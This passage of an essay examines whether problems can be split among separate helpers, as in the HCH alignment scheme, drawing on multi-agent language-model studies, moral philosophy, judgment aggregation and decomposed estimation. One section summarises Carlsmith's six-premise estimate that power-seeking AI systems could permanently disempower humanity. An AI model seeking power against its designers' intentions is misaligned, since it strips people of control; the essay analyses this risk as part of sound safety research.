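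Kim and colleagues found that a single agent answering a question about a merger worked through the news and then the company's filings, without getting very far into either. A team of agents divided the work, with one taking the news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, the task might be to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single search, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

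Exactness and decomposability are different properties, and a task can have one without the other. The recipe for a diorite wall in the game is as exact as a mathematical definition, and a program can check whether the wall exists, yet dividing the work made the results worse. Dividing the financial work improved the results, even though a question such as how a merger will affect a company's operations is much less exact.

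Kim and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They describe the financial work as structured, and its answers were definite enough to mark, so it is less exact than the game but still far from a question of ethics. They also attribute the difference to the game's steps depending on each other, and rate the two tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference between PlanCraft and the financial task may have other explanations. Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, and PlanCraft was above that threshold while the financial task was below it. This can't fully explain the difference, because the single agent also succeeded 52 per cent of the time on a benchmark of real software problems, and teams did only 2 to 15 per cent worse there. The shared budget also matters, because every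 message between agents used up tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that the single agent could spend on the problem. HCH has no such limit, so the results for PlanCraft partly show that teams are wasteful, which defenders of HCH have always been willing to accept.

The results also come from only six benchmarks, and the models are no longer the best available. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results (a cross-validated R² of 0.37). It correctly predicts the best kind of team 87 per cent of the time for new configurations on benchmarks used to fit it, but it is much less accurate at predicting success rates on other benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the small number of benchmarks, their most robust finding was the importance of how well a single agent does alone.

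A cleaner test would keep the exactness of the task fixed and change only how its parts depend on each other. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this with programming in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Teams of up to five agents had to complete twenty subtasks, each with a precise description and a test file. In one version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In another, ten formed a chain, each depending on the one before. In a third, sixteen depended on each other.

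Amdahl's law limits how much a team can gain in such cases. If a fraction p of the work can be done in parallel, s workers can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues set p at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, which gives five agents limits of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The real teams mostly stayed under these limits, and their speedups followed the predicted order, with almost no gain on the tasks that had the most dependencies. Every subtask in all three versions was exact and could be checked mechanically, so exactness can't explain the difference.

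But this experiment measured how long the teams took, and HCH doesn't need to be fast. A hundred people who must work one after another are no faster than one person, but they may still finish a job that would have exhausted that person. Whether they can finish it depends less on whether the steps come in a fixed order than on how much each person has to tell the next.

### A million moves

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move depends on the one before, so by Amdahl's law a team would be no faster than one player. But a player who takes over partway through needs to know only the current position and the last move. They alternate between moving the smallest disc round the pegs in a fixed direction and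 making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc.

Anchan and Sen (2026) report in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that MAKER, a system developed by Meyerson and colleagues, solved a puzzle of about a million steps without an error. It gave each move to fresh agents that saw only what they needed for that move. Several agents voted on each move, and an option won once it led by a fixed number of votes. The error rate per step stayed flat as the puzzle grew, whereas a single agent gets worse as the record of its earlier moves gets longer.

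Success here depends heavily on the voting. Suppose each agent is right 99 per cent of the time, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If a move has to be four votes ahead to win, the wrong one wins about once in 96 million (99⁴) steps. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99 per cent. With a single vote per move, it would be practically zero. This calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent.

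MAKER is the strongest evidence outside formal proofs that separate helpers can carry out an enormous task in tiny pieces, even when each step in a long chain depends on earlier ones. But people have known how to solve the puzzle since the nineteenth century, so this is evidence about carrying out a known method. The task is also one in which a single short message contains everything that matters.

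Anchan and Sen built a mathematical model of what happens when messages between agents are imperfect. A single agent makes more mistakes as it accumulates material, which they call an attention tax. A team loses some information whenever one agent summarises its work for another, which they call a handoff tax. Splitting the work helps once the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

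Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent that reconciles a company's ledger, one transaction per step. Each step adds some loss, and the chance of getting everything right is e to the power of minus the total loss. For a single agent, the loss at transaction t is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over 20 transactions that adds up to 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56, and e^−0.56 is about 57 per cent. A new agent starts again at t = 1, but each of its steps adds an extra 0.0015 because it has to keep a summary in view, and each handoff adds 0.02. They chose these figures to be plausible and did not measure them. These figures give the following chances of a perfect result.

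| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every five transactions | New agent for every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Some division helps a great deal on the longer ledgers, but dividing them as finely as possible works less well than changing agents every five transactions. On 20-transaction ledgers, the finest division is slightly worse than using a single agent. These results depend on the handoff penalty. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.02, each handoff spoils about 18 per cent of the attempts that pass through it, and a team that changes agents every five transactions gets only 41 per cent of the 20-transaction ledgers right, compared with 57 per cent for a single agent.

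Formal mathematics differs from other subjects in having an unusually low handoff tax, because a formal statement gives the next agent exactly what the last one meant. The judge who read about kids and brats received a handoff that had lost much of the meaning. The two taxes also make PlanCraft less puzzling. Making a wall takes three steps, so a single agent has hardly any attention tax to avoid, and a team incurs the handoff tax with no benefit.

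Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task with one language model. They measured how a single agent's accuracy declined and how much accuracy was lost in a handoff, and predicted from these measurements alone that teams would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. Teams did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. The shortest ledger they tried was already past the predicted turning point, so they didn't observe the change. A ledger is also a convenient test case, because an accountant can say in advance what has to be carried forward.

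Somebody still has to choose the split, and so far people have sometimes been much better at this than software. Anchan and Sen cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who tried six frameworks that automatically organise agents into teams. Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat the frameworks in almost every case, often for less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot to read, which the frameworks also failed, a decomposition designed by hand by an expert raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 57.0 to 96.5. This result strongly favours decomposition, but it is a slight problem for a scheme in which the helpers have to find the split themselves.

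### What a short answer can carry

Rafael Harth, the essayist who doubted that HCH would be superintelligent, suggests that a good subproblem is one with a short answer. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour comes away with many half-formed ideas that probably can't be explained briefly. But if they ask only how good a particular bishop move is, the answer may be just "that move is terrible", and they can remember that without the analysis behind it.

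Software has the same feature on a larger scale. Harth imagines a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write 50 lines an hour, the job takes 18,000 hours, and a hundred amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. Harth thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line gets harder to write as the program around it grows. The estimate is more accurate if the program can be divided into three parts with short descriptions of how they fit together, because each team's job is then only a little harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines.

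People thinking alone prefer subproblems with short answers, but they can manage without them. They can spend a day getting a feel for a problem and build on it the next day. A helper in a tree has no memory of the day before and can send back only a short message, so it doesn't help to ask them for a little progress at a time. They have to put what they have understood into words, and the person above them has to recover that understanding from the words. Little is lost when the message is "that move is terrible", but most of a feel for the position would be.

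A mathematical lemma can take years to prove but only one line to use, so the people who use it need little explanation. In the tree of theorems behind the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each link is just one statement. It is much harder to sum up in one statement what a transit planner has learned from a year of talking to people in the outer districts.

A short answer can also leave out something nobody knew they would need. One of Harth's readers objected that a team building the Android version of an app will do worse if it treats its part as a separate project, because it could have copied the iPhone team's design work. Even a clear interface between the two parts may leave out the information that would help the Android team most.

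### Engineers who keep explaining things

Steven Byrnes, who now works on AI safety, was the engineer whose team fixed problems with lasers by changing algorithms. He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, as long as they keep talking until they share an understanding of much of the project. But he expects a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely, because nobody would know enough about what they were supposed to be doing.

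On his last such job he often sketched the algorithms, read the specifications for the lasers and the chips, and worked out what the customer needed. He wasn't the best on the team at any of these, but he thinks this kind of design work is very hard unless one person has most of the relevant knowledge.

Byrnes also compares a mind to a meeting. Someone may sit silently through most of a meeting, then speak up because they tried a colleague's suggestion last week and it didn't work. Knowledge seems to work like this within one person too. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac, because they can recall exceptions when they become relevant. If the program handles file names, they remember that the two systems write them differently. In factored cognition, as Byrnes puts it, the helper comes to the meeting, presents a report and leaves,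 so they can't speak up if their knowledge becomes important an hour later.

This explains why exceptions are a problem for separate helpers better than any list of missing premises does. Nobody can ask a helper for a relevant exception before knowing what it would be an exception to. Byrnes calls himself only cautiously pessimistic, though. Harth independently reached a similar conclusion, but replied that a problem with factored cognition may be solvable.

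Defenders of decomposition can point to things people have built that no one person understands. The core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and a semiconductor factory has billions of components. Byrnes's experience with teams of ten doesn't explain these successes away. But the people who maintain Linux or run a chip factory may have known their own part for years, and they can call each other. Their success is evidence that no one needs to understand the whole project, which is a weaker claim than that each person needs only fifteen minutes and one question.

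Rohin Shah, who predicted the poor results of Ought's relay, has a better argument for optimism about AI in particular. A company has to train each new employee in how its people work together, so the amount of training grows with the number of employees. An AI model needs to learn this only once for all its copies, so they could use a far more elaborate system of communication than is practical for any human organisation. Wentworth, who rejected most of the other arguments for HCH, accepted this one, but thought its supporters should then be testing such systems on people now.

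Copies of a model also begin with the same general knowledge, so they already have some of the overlap that Byrnes's colleagues had to create by talking. They still differ in the information they have gathered since. For example, every copy has the information that Python programs can have trouble with file names, but only one has the information that *this* program saves its results under a name Windows doesn't allow.

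### When agents share what they know

If separate helpers lack overlapping knowledge, one remedy is to let them talk. Many researchers have built systems in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and try again. They usually call this debate, although no judge decides between two sides as in the scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including several on this kind of debate, to see whether the agents did better than one model with similar resources.

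Teams of models were about four percentage points less accurate on average than a single model that could try several times or had a matching budget. Their average accuracy was lower in all eight studies that allowed this comparison. In 53 of the 123 results where a team had beaten one attempt by a single model, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from a study by Choi and colleagues. One attempt by one model was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A vote on the answers the five agents gave before they read each other's would have been right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the discussion lowered the group's accuracy.

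A simple model in *PACE* shows how that can happen. If, in each round of discussion, 30 per cent of the wrong agents switch to the right answer and 10 per cent of the right ones switch to a wrong answer, the group moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent right, wherever it started. A group that starts at 60 per cent therefore improves, but one that starts at 80 per cent drops to 78 after one round, even though each wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as each right one.

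These results are weaker evidence about decomposition than they may seem, because in most such debates every agent has the whole question. *PACE* includes a proof that discussion cannot add information about the answer in this situation; for that, some agents must know things that others don't. Discussion can still help agents think, as it often helps people, but so can another attempt.

The proof includes an example of what can happen when they do. Three people each toss a coin in secret, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who has seen only one or two of the coins can say only that the chance is 50 per cent, while someone who has seen all three knows the answer. If a supervisor asks each person how likely the number is to be odd, the three replies are correct but useless. The supervisor can easily work out the answer by asking each person what their coin showed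 instead.

Ought's judges were in a similar position when they had to use a few quotations to estimate how likely a claim was. It might have been better to ask different helpers to read different paragraphs and write down everything they learned about the activists. But whoever asks for that must already suspect that the activists' ages matter, just as the supervisor has to know that the answer depends on the coins. It's obvious what matters when the problem is about three coins, but it wasn't obvious with Byrnes's laser.

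Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which the agents actually had different evidence. It used a task called Hidden Profile, which psychologists first designed for groups of people. Typically, the facts that everyone has point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. The agents, all copies of one openly available model, did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They also did worse than a control group whose messages had mismatched content. The agents could talk to each other as well as think separately, but they failed to bring the right facts together. This is a single experiment, and a stronger model might do much better.

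## Whether separate judgements can be recombined in ethics and policy

Even if each helper understands their part, remembers the exception that matters and fits everything important into a short message, somebody still has to combine the messages into an answer. In a proof, a rule of logic is enough for that.

Someone choosing between two transit systems has no such rule. The obvious substitute is to list the considerations for and against, decide how much each one counts, add up each side, and compare the totals. If moral considerations worked like that, ethical questions would split nearly as well as 12 × 17, because a helper could weigh one consideration without knowing the others.

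### Adding up moral considerations

Philosophers sometimes assume fixed weights of this sort without noticing. In 1975 James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting somebody die. He imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that this difference doesn't matter in itself.

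*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a pair of cases that suggests the opposite. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two injured people to hospital and sees a boulder rolling towards a third person, Charlie. Stopping to save Charlie would take so long that the other two would die, and it seems clear that the worker may drive on. In the second, the boulder blocks the road, and the worker can reach the hospital only by pushing it onto Charlie. It seems equally clear that the worker may not do that, although the choice is still between one life and two.

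If killing were worse than letting die by a fixed amount, that amount would have to be zero in the bathroom case and large in the mountain case. Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, traced this contradiction to the assumption that a factor which makes a moral difference in one case makes the same difference in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he also asked why people should combine the factors by adding them rather than, say, multiplying them.

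Multiplying fits these cases better. Suppose, with a made-up number, that a justification counts for only a tenth as much when people do harm as when they allow it. Saving two lives is a good enough reason to let Charlie die, but a tenth of that reason isn't enough to kill him. Smith's only reason is an inheritance, which justifies nothing, so the reduction makes no difference and he comes out no better or worse than Jones. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the distinction in a similar way. He thought doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, which doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified failure to save someone.

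So a stable principle may cover all four cases, and people could still divide the work. One helper could find out whether the harm was done or allowed, another could ask how much good it achieved, and a third could apply the principle. But they would have to know the principle before choosing the right questions. A helper who is asked only how much worse it is to kill than to let die can't give a useful number, because the answer depends on what the killing was for.

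Defenders of fixed weights have another reply, which would favour separate helpers. Perhaps killing always makes an act worse by the same amount, but people can't detect this in the bathroom cases because both men are so repulsive. Richard Trammell compared the problem to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice. The wines may still differ even if nobody can tell them apart. On this view, a helper who considers one factor without hearing about the greedy cousin might judge it more accurately than somebody who hears the whole story. That could well be true of some moral questions, but it doesn't explain the mountain cases, where the same people easily see a difference.

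### Finding parts that add up

Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that only a naive version of addition fails. His main example comes from Kant, who thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 2 |
| Vicious | −3 | 1 |

If happiness adds 4 to the value of a virtuous person's situation but subtracts 4 from a vicious person's, no single value for happiness can account for both effects. Brown argues that "this person is virtuous" and "this person is happy" are the wrong parts to add, because each implies that the person is virtuous or happy, and adding their values counts that shared content twice.

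We can avoid this by using smaller statements and giving each a value: 5 for "virtuous or unhappy", 1 for "virtuous or happy", 0 for "vicious or happy", and −4 for "vicious or unhappy". Exactly three of these are true of any person, and we add their values. The first three are true of someone virtuous and happy, so the total is 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. The last three are true of someone vicious and happy, so the total is 1 + 0 − 4 = −3. The totals for the other two cases are also correct.

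Brown shows that people can do this for practically any set of moral views, and concludes that this kind of additivity rules out almost nothing. But it wouldn't help anyone divide the work. Nobody can judge directly that the statement "this person is virtuous or unhappy" is worth 5. The only way to get the 5 is to work backwards from the values of all four complete cases, which the helpers were supposed to find.

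In *Is value additive?*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends a more useful form of addition. He would like to say that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, and he starts from things people want for their own sake, such as being free from pain. That suggests looking for more basic considerations whose weight stays the same. Perhaps what matters in Kant's case is that people get what they deserve, which always counts in favour. The parts may then add up, but they are larger, because a helper needs to know both how good and how happy someone is to judge whether they have got what they deserve.

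### A lie at the card table

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known opponent of moral principles, thinks such dependence is everywhere, a view called holism about reasons. Tsu explains in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* that, for Dancy, a feature that is a reason to do something in one situation may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The fact that a statement is a lie is normally a reason not to make it, but in a game of bluff it can be a reason to make it.

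Suppose Anna and Ben are playing poker. Anna tells Ben she has a strong hand when she has a weak one, and he believes her and loses £40. One helper learns only that Anna deceived Ben, another only that Ben lost money because he believed someone, and a third only that Anna gained from somebody else's mistake. All three may count their fact against her. A fourth learns only that two people were playing poker, and correctly judges this to be neither good nor bad. The total goes heavily against Anna, although all she did was play poker well.

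More careful weighing wouldn't prevent this. Dancy calls the game an enabler, something that allows another feature to be a reason but isn't itself a reason for or against anything. It therefore has a weight of zero, and anyone who adds up the weights will leave it out even though it changes the verdict.

People who believe in moral principles can accept all of this. They can write the exception into the principle, so that it is wrong to deceive people unless they have agreed to a game that permits it. They can also say that the basic wrong is abusing somebody's trust, and that Ben wasn't relying on Anna's honesty. Some considerations do seem to have the same force everywhere. It is hard to think of a case where an animal's suffering doesn't count at all against the act that causes it. The dispute is still open. Schroeder's *A Matter of Principle* (2007) reviews Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles*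 together with a book on the other side, *Principled Ethics* by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge.

On a more modest view, considerations have default weights. A lie counts against an act unless something cancels or reverses that weight, much as Toulmin's Harry is presumably a British subject. The helpers could then report the default weights while somebody else looks for anything that would change them. This works easily in the poker case because everyone knows the game allows bluffing. It works less well when the exception is new or when two harmless-looking facts matter only in combination, since whoever looks for exceptions must then see the facts together.

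The philosopher W. D. Ross took a position between fixed weights and Dancy's holism. He thought people have several general duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that each always counts for something. When duties conflict, one may be more important in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do overall. If you have promised to meet a friend and pass a road accident on the way, you should probably stop and help, but the promise still counts and you owe your friend an explanation.

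If Ross is right, separate helpers can each look for one duty, and what they find stays true whatever the others report, so only the final weighing needs somebody who sees everything. If Dancy is right, helpers can't tell whether their own fact counts for or against an action until they know the other facts. The additive view would let them do all the work separately. Ordinary moral thinking seems to contain examples of each, so it would be a mistake to choose one method for all moral questions.

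### Three judges and a contract

Although the vagueness of moral language might explain all these cases, recombination can also fail when every statement is exact and everyone accepts the rule that connects them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a court with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

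| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the judges has made a mistake in logic. Yet a majority believes that the contract was valid, a majority believes that the defendant broke it, and a majority rejects the conclusion that the defendant is liable, which follows from these two beliefs. The court will therefore find the defendant liable if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

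List and Pettit also describe a case where everyone rejects the conclusion. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should give it up only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different premise, so a two-to-one majority accepts each one, but nobody wants to give up the pay rise. A supervisor who saw only the three majority opinions would conclude that they should give it up.

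A cleverer way of voting doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions for questions linked in this way:

- It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's opinions are complete and logically consistent.
- It treats all the people alike, so it doesn't matter who holds which opinion.
- It treats all the questions alike, so the same pattern of votes always gives the same result.
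- The group's own opinions are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

A group has to give up one of these. It could require more than a simple majority, but with three linked questions the majority would have to be more than two thirds. In a court of three judges, all three would have to agree, so the court would decide nothing in this case. The group could instead let one person break the deadlock, or let its answers to the premises determine the conclusion.

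A tree of helpers uses this last method, assigning the premises to different people and taking no separate vote on the conclusion. But people don't always agree on which claims are the premises. The employees may be more certain that they shouldn't give up their pay than that the guard would work, and could reasonably treat the first as a reason to doubt the second. Whoever designs the tree decides which of these opinions overrides the other.

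It is also not clear that a court should always vote on the premises rather than the conclusion. Suppose that each judge is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently. A majority of three is then right about a premise 78 per cent of the time. If the defendant is liable, a court that votes on the premises will find him liable in 0.784², or 61 per cent, of cases, compared with 48 per cent for a court that votes on the conclusion. But if the contract was valid and the defendant kept to it, voting on the premises wrongly finds him liable in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the judges vote on the conclusion. The better method therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and none of the helpers has been asked to judge that.

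The dilemma arises only when people disagree, so it is a smaller problem for HCH, where every helper is a copy of one person. It also doesn't arise in formal mathematics, because a proof assistant accepts a lemma if given a valid proof, however many people doubt it. Political questions usually have no equivalent of a proof, and people may be asking them because they disagree.

### Wicked problems

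In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) raise an objection that applies before anyone has split the question. They distinguish "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Tame problems include solving an equation, finding the structure of a chemical compound, and trying to force checkmate in five moves. In each case it is clear what the person has to do and whether they have done it. Rittel and Webber think that nearly all questions of public policy are wicked, from where to build a motorway to what schools should teach.

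For a tame problem, somebody can write down everything a competent person needs to solve it. Rittel and Webber argue that nobody can do this in advance for a wicked problem, because the information a person needs depends on which solution they have in mind. Their main example is poverty. If poverty means low income, we have to ask what causes it. The cause might be a weak economy, in which case we need to know about investment and trade, or a lack of skills, in which case we need to know about schools and where they are failing. It might also be poor health, and anyone who says the problem is a lack of mental health services has already said what to do about it.

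That is awkward for the person at the top of a tree. If they split the question of how to reduce poverty into questions about jobs, schools and clinics, they have chosen three remedies before any helper has started. The helper who studies schools may find that the children are too hungry to learn. With only one question and no view of the rest, the helper can only report this, and the person at the top must then decide whether to start again with a different list. Rittel and Webber also describe societies as networks in which the output of one system is an input to others, so a remedy in one place may cause a worse problem elsewhere.

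Rittel and Webber overstate their case when they say that describing a wicked problem requires a list of all conceivable solutions. City officials can see that a school breakfast would do some good without knowing every possible remedy. Mathematicians also revise their questions as they learn more, as they did when Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions turned out to have exceptions. But once they have settled on a statement, they can tell whether they have proved it. Social problems, by contrast, are at best "re-solved" over and over again, according to Rittel and Webber, because there is no point at which everyone must agree that the work is finished.

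They also admit that planners have solved many social problems. By 1973 American cities had paved streets, clean water and sewers. Planners could divide this work among specialists because nearly everyone agreed on what was wrong. These problems were as social as poverty, but they had a widely accepted test of success. That agreement disappeared when planners turned to questions about who should benefit. So a policy question may become easier to split when people agree on what would count as an answer, even if nobody finds a more exact way to state the question.

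### When splitting an estimate helps

Some planning questions do have a right answer, such as how many people use a bus service in a year, so researchers can test whether split or whole judgements come closer to it. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) did this with 151 students in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. About half of the students estimated a quantity directly. The others estimated several parts, from which the researchers calculated the total.

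One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. People given the split version estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of film that was colour. The correct answer was 51 million packs. In one group, the median direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 21.1, and the median split estimate by a factor of 2.1. When the same group estimated the weight of tobacco the country produced, the median direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 103.2, and the median split estimate by a factor of 2.1.

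Splitting a question into parts gave worse estimates than answering it directly in only one of 13 comparisons. It helped least when the students already roughly knew the answer. Their direct estimates of the number of families in the country were wrong by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4, and splitting barely changed this. The largest numerical gain came on a question about how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in to win a rock concert. Even with splitting, those estimates were wrong by a factor of nearly 150 or more.

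The researchers wrote the splits themselves, without knowing the answers. They also compared 11 people who had to split two problems on their own with 11 people who were given a split. Those who made their own did worse on both problems. The differences weren't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people, but a scheme in which the helpers choose the subquestions depends on their ability to split problems.

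Almost two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting can also make estimates worse. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or in parts to be multiplied together. The table gives the average factor by which the estimates were wrong, where 1 is a perfect estimate. The average is a geometric mean, so that one wild guess doesn't dominate.

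| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
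| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved five of the last six answers, which are all in the millions or billions, and improved two of them by a very large margin. It made three of the first four worse, and those four are all below 5,000. People find very large numbers hard to imagine, so it helps to replace one with smaller numbers they know something about. As an example of this difficulty, MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other researchers cited the figure without questioning it.

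Splitting a question is likely to help only if people know the parts better than the whole. They didn't when they estimated the number of Argentine immigrants. The estimates of the parts varied as much as the direct estimates of the total, and multiplying them widened the spread. The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of 10, while the middle half of the multiplied estimates spanned a factor of nearly 140. Errors in the same direction are a particular danger because they compound. If two parts are both 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

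These experiments are fairly good evidence that splitting a problem can improve an estimate when people would otherwise have no idea of the answer, but poor evidence that it makes a reasonable estimate precise. Across all ten problems, 10.9 per cent of direct estimates were within a tenth of the true value, compared with 9.0 per cent of split ones. The same person also estimated all the parts of a problem, and the arithmetic for combining them was never in doubt.

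### Six premises about AI

Joe Carlsmith used multiplication on a much harder question in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He wanted to estimate the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

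1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation (65 per cent).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
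5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent.

Few people could defend the difference between 40 and 50 per cent on any one of these premises. But if we raise every figure by ten points (capping the last at 100 per cent), the product is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1, or about 13 per cent. If we lower every figure by ten points, it is about 1.6 per cent. Two people who were slightly more and slightly less worried than Carlsmith at each step would therefore disagree by a factor of about eight. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. A generally cautious or alarmed person could easily make such an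 error on all six premises.

Critics argue more specifically that long lists of premises make the final probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100 per cent, so each added premise lowers the product. They also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. If two events each have a probability of 50 per cent but always happen together, the probability of both is 50 per cent, but someone who judges them separately and multiplies will get 25 per cent. The outcome could also happen in a way the list leaves out.

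The same method can give the opposite impression if someone lists what has to go *right*. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, has argued that survival requires many separate successes. Suppose there are five, each with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of disaster is about 67 per cent. Every figure here seems moderate too. The multiplication is as exact as it is in a proof, but it doesn't determine which list to use.

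Carlsmith acknowledged that an argument with many premises can lead to estimates that are too low. His probabilities are conditional, which avoids the mistake of treating linked events as independent, as long as people actually imagine the earlier premises coming true. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He treated the numbers as a way to open his view to criticism, not as a measurement, and spelling out the premises does help with that. A reader who thinks the first two are now certain can set their probabilities to 1, keep the others and get about 10 per cent, and another reader can see exactly where they disagree.

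Conditional probabilities, though, make it harder to divide the premises among separate helpers. To judge whether a loss of control would grow until humanity lost power, a helper has to imagine how the earlier premises came true. The answer depends on whether, for example, engineers missed a subtle fault in one system or companies knowingly used thousands of unsafe ones. Helpers told only to "assume premises 1 to 4" have to guess how those premises came true, and if two of them guess differently, their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied together.

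### Separate ratings before an overall judgement

People can get some of the benefits of splitting a decision into parts without using a formula to make the final choice. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researchers Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a procedure for large decisions, such as whether to buy another company. The people in charge first agree on a short list of things to assess, such as the quality of the other company's managers and the likely savings. They then rate each one on its own evidence, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have finished rating, with all the ratings in front of them.

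The order matters because first impressions affect later ratings. Someone who likes the managers tends to find the savings more plausible too, and ends up with five favourable ratings that all reflect one opinion. Rating each factor separately makes it more likely that the ratings will differ when the evidence is mixed. The procedure doesn't require combining the ratings into a total, so the buyer can still reject the purchase because of a single terrible rating. A transit planner could use it without deciding in advance how many minutes of walking are worth a million pounds.

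Much of the evidence comes from choosing people for jobs. In the 1950s Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's recruit interviews. Interviewers had chatted with each recruit and formed a general impression, which was almost useless for predicting how the recruit would do. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as sociability and responsibility, and score each trait before going on to the next. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

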